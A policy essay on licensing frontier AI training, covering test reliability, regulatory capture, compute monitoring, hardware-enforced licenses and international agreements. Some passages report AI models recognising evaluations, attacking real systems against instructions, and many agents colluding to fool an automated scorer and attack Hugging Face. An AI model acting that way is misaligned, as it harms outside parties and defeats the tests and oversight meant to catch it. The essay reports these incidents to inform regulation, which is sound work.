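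The OpenAI results are no easier to interpret. When GPT-5.5 held back from attacking, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack where attacking is easier. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results from its tools were fabricated. It may have attacked more often than it would on a real network because it had concluded that nobody could get hurt.

Questioning the model doesn't solve the problem either. The AISI researchers edited the notes Mythos 5 used to resume its original task, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person. As the evidence grew, the model more often answered, when asked, that an attack would do real harm. But it still attacked when they let it continue the task, including in 3 of 25 runs after they added a section telling it not to. A board that relied on the model's answers could have approved it without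 learning that it would still attack.

Anthropic also looks for signs of test awareness in its models' internal activity. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it found awareness that appeared to affect a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior. A licensing board could require that estimate.

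Some dangerous behavior may never appear in a test. AISI found no sabotage when it gave three older Claude models safety research to do, but warned that a sophisticated model might sabotage the work only when it was confident of success. A board should treat a dangerous result as strong evidence that a system is unsafe, but a clean result as only weak evidence that it is safe, especially if the model recognized the test.

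### Tests that cause the harm

A license that covers only deployment can come too late, because testing a system before deployment can be dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 joined the attack.

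OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and the agents worked together to find ways to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Some of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

A deployment license would not have covered that internal model. It might even have made such an accident more likely, because developers would have to run tests of this kind to get evidence for their applications. A license for training or internal use could set conditions for the tests, such as isolating the model and monitoring it continuously. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in the year's incidents.

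Government testers need the same rules. AISI deliberately left internet access on in its July test and had no system for monitoring the runs live. It admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider that risk as models improved.

Developers can also miss incidents in their own records. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August it found a fourth case, from January, which it had missed because the first search overlooked some of the transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. A regulator that relied on the first report would have missed the January case, even though the report was honest.

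### How many decisions would be wrong?

Suppose an agency receives 20 applications a year, and 2 of the models are unsafe. Its tests catch 80 percent of unsafe models and wrongly flag 10 percent of safe ones. These numbers are invented, but they show how errors add up:

refusals = (2 × 0.8) + (18 × 0.1) = 1.6 + 1.8 = 3.4

On average, 1.8 of the 3.4 refusals are wrong, so more than half the refused developers have a legitimate complaint. This happens even though 90 percent of safe models pass the tests, because there are nine times as many safe models as unsafe ones. The agency also approves 0.4 unsafe models a year, or one every two and a half years.

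Now suppose that models learn to recognize the tests, which then catch only half of the unsafe ones.

| Yearly average | Tests catch 80% | Tests catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models refused | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Safe models refused | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| All refusals | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Unsafe models approved | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The agency now approves two and a half times as many unsafe models, but it refuses fewer applications, so its statistics look better. Officials could easily conclude that developers had become more careful.

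Wrong refusals alone don't make a strong case against licensing. In the original example, the agency keeps 1.6 unsafe models off the market but also refuses 1.8 safe ones. Leaving aside the cost of testing, this is worthwhile if an unsafe model does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. With the weaker tests, that threshold rises to 1.8 times. A disaster would do far more harm than this, so even poor tests can justify a power to refuse. But the calculation leaves out any carelessness that approval might cause. If hospitals dropped their own checks because W-5 had a license, the 0.4 unsafe models that the agency still approves could do more damage than they would have done without licensing.

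### Staff, secrecy and dependence

Most of the people best able to judge frontier models work for the companies that build them. Smith notes that the federal government lacks expertise in machine learning, and suggests that speed may be the most important attribute of a licensing body. Ordinary federal salaries are capped just below $200,000 a year, while leading developers pay senior researchers many times that. Congress has let some financial regulators set higher pay scales and could do the same for an AI regulator, but that pay would still be unlikely to match the companies' best offers.

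In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the center could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on the capacity of the center's staff. The center would also develop some of its methods with the companies whose models it tested. Khan thinks the government could build the capacity it lacks. She argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government tests could be faster and more independent than tests by a new industry of private assessors.

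Deadlines can also make reviews worse. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before an FDA deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed the data. If the effect is real, an AI agency should be able to extend a deadline for a stated reason, so that it isn't forced into a rushed approval or an unjustified refusal.

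Outside investigators depend on developers for access. The METR team spent six days at OpenAI and could study more than a thousand transcripts, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR stood by its conclusions but admitted that some judgment calls were affected by its need for good relations with companies and its wish not to discourage them from inviting investigators. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR had urged companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder. A licensing agency could demand access by law instead of relying on an invitation.

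The agency would need to keep its test questions confidential, because developers could train models to pass published ones and some questions might help criminals. But if it published nothing, outsiders could not tell whether it treated applicants equally. It could publish the standards and each model's results, and let judges examine the questions when a developer challenged a refusal.

### Who gains from a license?

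Licensing can protect large companies from competition. In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), Lacy Glenn Thomas found that after the FDA introduced stricter drug rules in the 1960s, research productivity fell sharply at small American drug companies. It fell much less at large companies, which gained sales because they had fewer competitors. AI licensing could have a similar effect. Khan compares the tests and audits in OpenAI's proposal to a tollbooth that a startup would reach just as it tried to join the frontier.

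Airlines are a more extreme example. Between 1950 and 1974 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly scheduled routes between American states, received 79 applications from would-be airlines and approved none. But the board judged whether the public needed another airline, while the FAA judged safety. After Congress removed the economic controls in 1978, many new airlines entered the market, even though they still had to satisfy the FAA. An AI licensing board should therefore have no authority to consider whether the market needs another developer.

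A license also gives politicians leverage over the companies that need it. In 1972 President Nixon told aides that the Washington Post, which was investigating Watergate, would have trouble renewing its television licenses. Some of his supporters soon challenged the license renewals of two of its stations in Florida. The Post kept the licenses, but only after a long and expensive fight. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. The Commerce Department bureau that processes those licenses later handled the restrictions on Fable 5.

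Politically connected companies may also get better treatment. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, by Veljko Fotak and colleagues, examined requests for exemptions from Trump's first tariffs on Chinese goods. Companies that had donated to Republicans were more likely to get exemptions, and companies that had donated to Democrats were less likely. Officials had wide discretion, handled a great many requests, and explained their decisions only briefly. An AI board would handle far fewer cases, so reporters and courts could watch each one more closely, but each decision would also be worth much more to the applicant.

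Regulators can also be too friendly to the companies they oversee. The Minerals Management Service collected the government's income from offshore oil and regulated drilling safety. Government investigators found that some inspectors had accepted meals and sports tickets from oil companies. The government broke up the service after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010. The Commerce Department would have a similar conflict of interest if it licensed frontier models, because it also promotes American AI exports.

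### Can better rules prevent this?

Published standards are the best protection against favoritism, and they would help an honest agency answer a charge of retaliation like the one Anthropic brought against the Pentagon. But AI standards may soon be out of date. The public comment process for changing them guards against capture, as Khan notes, but it takes time. Congress could set the acceptable level of risk in law and let the agency replace individual tests quickly, as long as it publishes its reasons.

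Independent verifiers would reduce the agency's workload, but a developer that chooses and pays its own verifier can look for a lenient one. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, suggests a remedy. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, and their work was checked at random. They were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. An AI agency could assign verifiers in the same way, though with so few qualified people it might struggle to find any who had never worked for the applicant.

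ARI adds that the government must keep the power to act when private checks fail. It says each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, which is a good reason not to let developers write the standards that verifiers apply.

Appeals would correct some of the 1.8 wrongful refusals in the example but do little about the 0.4 unsafe approvals, because a successful applicant has no reason to appeal. Since only refusals would be appealed, officials could become more lenient over time. Requiring written reasons for approvals as well as refusals would give legislators and outside experts specific reasoning to criticize.

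Exemptions for small companies help most when they make a review cheaper but still require it. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug, but can waive the fee for a small company's first application. The company still has to prove that its drug is safe. An AI agency could likewise offer startups free testing and computing power. This would partly address the complaint that licensing entrenches large companies, without exempting dangerous models from review because their developers are small.

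### Who should hold the power?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory body for AI. The obvious American precedent is FINRA, which brokerage firms pay for and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. A similar body for AI could pay more than a federal agency and hire specialists quickly. It could also revise its tests without full federal rulemaking, although the SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules.

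But FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, and few of them could hurt it much by withholding money or cooperation. A frontier AI body might have five important members, each supplying a large share of its budget and expertise. Self-regulation can fail even with thousands of members. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had not properly policed dealers who coordinated their prices.

The nuclear industry shows when self-regulation can work. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. They had a strong reason to cooperate, since another accident could have ruined them all, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could still close a plant that ignored the institute. AI developers have a similar interest in avoiding a disaster, but unlike plant operators, they compete to release models first.

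A self-regulatory body could therefore develop tests and inspect developers, but the government should make the final decision on a license. The law may require this anyway. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

A federal agency would have clearer authority to refuse a model, would answer to Congress and the courts, and could run its own tests. The White House was reviewing this option in July 2026. Smith suggests several bodies that could handle licensing, including the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new commission. The Energy Department, with its national laboratories and supercomputers, would have the technical advantage and less of a conflict over exports than Commerce.

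The main weakness of any such agency is that the president can influence its decisions. Congress designed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to be independent, but Trump dismissed one of its members in June 2025 without giving a public reason. He had already ordered independent agencies to send their important rules to the White House for review. An AI agency that the president could direct case by case would give Anthropic little more protection than the company had in June 2026, when it negotiated with the White House over Fable 5. Congress can't fully prevent the president from directing the agency, but it could require officials to publish the test results and reasons behind each decision, and to record every contact with the White House about an application.

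## Could a refusal be enforced on the chips, at home and abroad?

A government could enforce a refusal at home with little new technology, because a frontier developer can't easily hide a data center and has a business to lose. The United States would find it much harder to enforce one abroad. Export licenses keep many advanced chips from Chinese companies, but they would not stop an American developer from taking a refused project to a friendly country.

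Suppose Congress has passed a licensing law and the board refuses to let Wexford train W-5, which needs 50,000 chips for 69 days. The officials' next step depends on whether Wexford rents or owns the chips.

### Rented chips

The simplest way to stop Wexford is for its cloud company to suspend its account. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers this possible today, since cloud companies already cut off customers who break their terms. To suspend accounts on the government's behalf, a cloud company has to know who is renting its chips, how much computing they do and whether they hold a license.

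A know-your-customer rule would require the cloud company to check Wexford's identity, owners, key staff and stated purpose, much as a bank does. No federal law requires such checks when an American company rents chips in the United States. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require identity checks on foreign customers, but the department had only proposed a rule when Trump revoked the order. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify their biggest customers and be able to cut off their access.

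The cloud company already knows how much computing Wexford does, because it bills by the chip and the hour. Ansari describes a proposal to set off warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without anyone looking at the customer's code or data. At W-5's assumed speed, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. If Wexford had never applied for a license, a warning at half that amount would reach officials on day 29, four weeks before the run crossed the threshold. No federal law now requires such a warning.

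No training license exists, so cloud companies don't check for one. A licensing law could forbid them to rent more than a certain number of chips to customers unless they have a license. The law would need to penalize companies that didn't check, because some have a financial interest in their customers. Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic.

Each cloud company also sees only its own part of a training run that uses several providers, so one agency would have to collect the reports and add them up.

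### Owned chips

If Wexford owns its chips, officials first have to know where they are. The US duty to report large clusters ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked. EU rules require most data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use each year. These reports help officials find a site but don't show what is being trained there.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but the sites it located held only 15 percent of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and had no legal power to demand answers. A government could ask the sellers, and Belfield thinks a chip register could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

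Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. No American law gives officials a general right to enter a data center for this purpose, and the EU AI Act's provision on evaluating models doesn't mention entering buildings. If Congress created AI inspectors, they would usually need a warrant when an owner turned them away. The Supreme Court required one for workplace safety inspections in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), though it let judges issue warrants based on a neutral inspection plan, without evidence of a violation.

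If the inspectors found W-5 in training, the government could ask a court to order Wexford to stop, and executives who disobeyed could go to jail.

Fines alone might not be enough. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for defying an emergency order is $10 million a day. If unlicensed training were fined at that rate, Wexford would owe $690 million for the whole run, about four times what it pays for the chips. A company that expected to earn billions from W-5 might accept that, so officials would need the court order as well.

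### Checking the developer's figures

Ansari points out that the American, European and British approaches have all relied on developers to report their own compute figures. None of these governments has set up an independent technical check.

Billing records can expose a large lie about how much computing a training run used, but they can't settle a close case. Suppose Wexford claims that W-5 took only 9 × 10^25 FLOP and therefore needed no license, and the records show 83 million chip-hours. If the chips ran at 30 percent of their rated speed, Wexford's figure is right. If they ran at 50 percent, the total was about 1.5 × 10^26, well above the threshold. Officials would need detailed training logs to determine the actual speed. H100 chips have counters that record operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to provide evidence against a dishonest owner.

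Lawmakers could avoid this dispute by setting the threshold in chip-hours, adjusted for each chip's rated speed, because inspectors can count chip-hours much more easily. But a developer that used its chips inefficiently would then need a license for a smaller training run than an efficient one would.

Software can also help officials tell training from other work. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Those tests involved customers who weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on disguised work.

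Training spread over distant sites is harder to detect and can't be shut down from a single point. According to research that Ansari cites, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, one two-thousandth of W-5's total. The method is therefore not yet proven for frontier models, but it could become a serious problem for a law with a low threshold.

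### A license inside the chip

Under a hardware license, chips would run large jobs only with a signed permission that expires. This would restrict the chips directly, whereas cloud companies, inspectors and judges act on the people who control the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor.

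The regulator would use a secret digital key to sign each license. The license could state which chips it covers, how large a run it permits and when it expires. The guarantee processor could check the signature but not produce one. During training, each processor would attach to its results a record of the operations used to produce them, so the chips could jointly keep a running total of operations. The processors would block any step that would take the total above the permitted limit.

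The regulator would revoke a license by refusing to renew it. A stop signal would be unreliable because the chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip, but a license can expire without one. Chips with expired licenses could still do smaller jobs if the rules always allowed such jobs.

The length of the license determines how fast a refusal takes effect. Suppose the board had approved W-5 and changed its mind on day 40. If Wexford had renewed a 30-day license on day 30, its chips would keep training until day 60, two days after W-5 passed 10^26 FLOP. With a 90-day license, Wexford could finish the run. A one-day license would stop the run within a day, but a one-day failure at the agency could halt every licensed run in the country.

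One government could hold the key, or several could share control. If any one government's signature were enough, Wexford could take its refused application to another. If all of them had to sign, each could veto everyone else's training. Petrie and colleagues also mention a majority rule, which would avoid both problems but could leave a country unable to approve a run on its own territory.

Parts of this system already exist. The H100 has a built-in identity key, can check that its basic software is genuine, and can encrypt work so that the data center's owner can't read it. When Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025, this protection didn't yet work for jobs that used several chips together, though Nvidia had suggested its next generation of chips would support them. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, which shows that digital permissions on chips can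 work commercially. The guarantee processor and its enclosure exist only as designs. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security and the complexity of the rules they can enforce.

Hardware licenses would also give officials an easy way to abuse their power. An agency could punish a critic by finding an excuse not to renew a license, without a court order or a cloud company's help. Congress could require the agency to get a court's approval before letting an existing license lapse, except in an emergency.

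### What works today

Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms and sorted them by readiness. "Near-term" means engineers could build the mechanism without fundamental research. Some mechanisms have two ratings because a simple version is closer to ready than a secure one.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Ready | Cover one provider at a time and no privately owned chips |
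| Software that recognizes training | Ready with honest customers; near-term otherwise | Untested against systematic disguise |
| Know-your-customer checks | Near-term | Providers have to share information |
| Power monitoring | Ready as a rough check; near-term for identifying AI | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Operation counters secure enough for regulators | Needs research | No working prototype |
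| Chip location checks | Near-term in software; secure hardware needs research | Don't show what a chip is doing |
| Chip register | Near-term; analysis of trade data is ready | Depends on complete reports |
| Protected computing areas that prove what ran | Needs research | Don't yet cover frontier-sized jobs |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Needs research | No efficient, provably secure method |
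| Guarantee processor | Needs research | Strong physical security could take years |
| Remote proof of a chip's software and license | Near-term on commercial chips; secure version needs research | Weak against a state that holds the chip |
| Joint control of training by several parties | Speculative | No prototype |
| Physical inspection | Ready | Takes many staff and isn't continuous |
| Cloud cutoff | Ready | Doesn't reach owned chips or foreign providers |
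| Limits on connections between chips | Near-term for limits on cluster size; speculative inside chips | Training needs fewer fast connections than before |
| Off switches inside chips | Needs research | Only new chips would have them |
| Remote disabling | Needs research; politically speculative | Buyers' governments would object |
| Chip export controls | Ready | Smuggling and resale through third countries |
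| Compute licensing | Reporting is ready; enforcement by chips needs research | Developers can gain ability without a large run |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Ready for some equipment; near-term for a full system | Depends on a few suppliers |

These ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. The rating for compute licensing is also easy to misread. Ansari's examples are the EU's threshold and Executive Order 14110, and neither includes a power to refuse a training run.

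The mechanisms a domestic regulator needs most, including billing records, inspections and cloud cutoff, are ready or nearly ready. Rivals who don't trust each other also need secure counters and proofs of training, which are years away. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop secure features for chips, and another 4 years before enough chips have them. If work began in April 2026, enough chips would therefore have these features between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari fears that chip production could by then have spread to too many countries for governments to insist on them. Efficiency gains add to the time pressure by reducing the compute a model needs.

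### Chips that leave the country

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These controls are the closest thing to a training license now in force, because officials can withhold the chips before anyone trains a model on them.

Officials both loosened and tightened the controls in 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. On May 31 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance confirming that companies headquartered in China need licenses for advanced chips even outside China.

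The November rule on remote access went further by requiring foreign data centers, chip factories and exporters to investigate who owns their customers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This creates a kind of know-your-customer duty abroad that American cloud companies don't have at home. Data centers that already served the restricted companies have 90 days to get a license or face possible restrictions on future chips. The restricted companies are those headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, a list of more than 20 that includes China, Iran and North Korea, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

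The license requirement begins above 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 H100s reach that threshold, and they would take more than a year to complete a 10^25 FLOP run. Morrison Foerster notes that linked data centers count as one, and that an operator may need a license if it starts serving a restricted company after the chips arrive. Without a license, a Chinese developer could therefore rent enough foreign chips for small experiments but could not lawfully train a frontier model on them.

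Smuggling weakens all these rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, nine times as many as Wexford needs for W-5. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments had found diversion "relatively small and insignificant", which is hard to maintain if the newer estimate is even roughly right. The controls may still have slowed Chinese developers, because smuggled chips cost more and may be scattered among many buyers.

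The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would help officials notice when exported chips go missing. One method is to send a chip a coded message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could run these checks worldwide for less than $1 million over several years.

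The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

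The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead of location checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections should be random or come at very short notice. The objection is sound, because an owner who knows the date can prepare. In November, lawmakers were negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defense act. The bill covers only exported chips, so it would not help enforce a refusal at home.

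### Would a refused developer move abroad?

American export law would not prevent Wexford from training W-5 in another country. The company could generally send chips to a data center in Norway without a license. The November rule added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of chips being diverted, but exempts companies with American headquarters if the exporter files reports.

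Congress could require Wexford to hold a training license wherever in the world it trains. The law would have to say so clearly, because the Supreme Court presumes that federal statutes apply only inside the United States (*Morrison v. National Australia Bank*, 2010). Wexford would then have to become a foreign company to escape the requirement. It might lose staff, investors and access to American customers, and the United States could refuse it new chips. Belfield notes that chips go out of date too quickly for anyone to stockpile them for long. A country that set itself up as a "compute haven" would depend on the same chip suppliers.

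Most developers would probably rather change their plans than move abroad, though no country has yet tested this by refusing a frontier training run. It is more likely that a foreign rival would get ahead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That estimate is for a halt to all American frontier development, but if the board refused only W-5, Wexford's American competitors would carry on.

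China has less computing power with which to catch up. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That can still be enough to train a dangerous model. If Colossus 2 had the computing power of, for illustration, a million H100s, the Chinese site would have the equivalent of 70,000 and could train W-5 in about seven weeks. The gap will probably matter more for the next generations of models and for the experiments that lead to them.

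China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The US government took the opposite position in June, when it treated access to Claude as an export. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

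Chip controls can't withdraw weights that are already public, because running a copy takes too few chips to show up in a register. China's draft exempts technology that open-source releases have already made public. In January 2025, the United States created an export classification for certain model weights, which also excluded published ones. It never enforced the classification, and the November rule abolished it. Petrie and colleagues suggest encrypting weights so that only approved chips can run them, but a developer would have to do this before anyone else obtained an unencrypted copy.

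### Joint licenses and treaties

International agreements could make a refusal harder to evade. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to set common standards and check that countries follow them, and a Secure Chips Agreement under which members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that comply. The agreement would need only a few members at first, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the chip supply chain.

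Belfield concedes that such a system would encourage smuggling and divide the world into countries that are allowed the chips and countries that aren't, and that it could antagonize China. He expects the agency to start without China. The system could also take a long time to set up. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but governments didn't agree on its model rules for inspections until the early 1970s.

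Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a much stricter agreement, led by the United States and China. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. W-5 would exceed the 10^24 limit by a factor of 120. A run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $14,000 at the $2 per chip-hour assumed for Wexford, so the approval requirement would also cover many university projects.

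Members would also have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored site. That threshold is reasonable because 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The agreement would also restrict some AI research to keep better methods from defeating these limits. In the United States, restricting research would raise free speech objections that a limit on chips mostly avoids.

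The proposal's supporters think it would have been technically sufficient in late 2025. They acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful AI, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and that governments lack the political will to adopt it. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone may accept these drawbacks, but a ban at 10^24 would be far out of proportion for a government that mainly fears cyberattacks.

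Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. They think inspectors could reliably watch declared data centers and track new chips from the factory, but they are much less confident about finding existing chips that nobody has declared. Small sites are harder to spot than large ones because they resemble ordinary buildings and leave fewer records. A lower treaty threshold means inspectors must find smaller sites, so a limit of 10^24 would be considerably harder to verify than one of 10^26. Starting early would help because every year adds more unregistered chips.

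The talks between the United States and China in 2026 produced nothing close to this. Neither government announced anything that would limit training or oblige one country to respect the other's refusals. After a summit in September, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported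 that no written statement from the talks mentioned this.

A simpler step, which allies could take without waiting for China, is to consult one another about refusals. The Australia Group, in which more than 40 countries coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, already has such a rule to prevent undercutting. Members tell one another when they refuse a license, and consult the country that refused before approving essentially the same sale. If AI regulators did the same, Norway would hear why the American board had refused W-5 before deciding whether Wexford could train it there. Each country would first need a law that lets it refuse a training run, and none has one yet.
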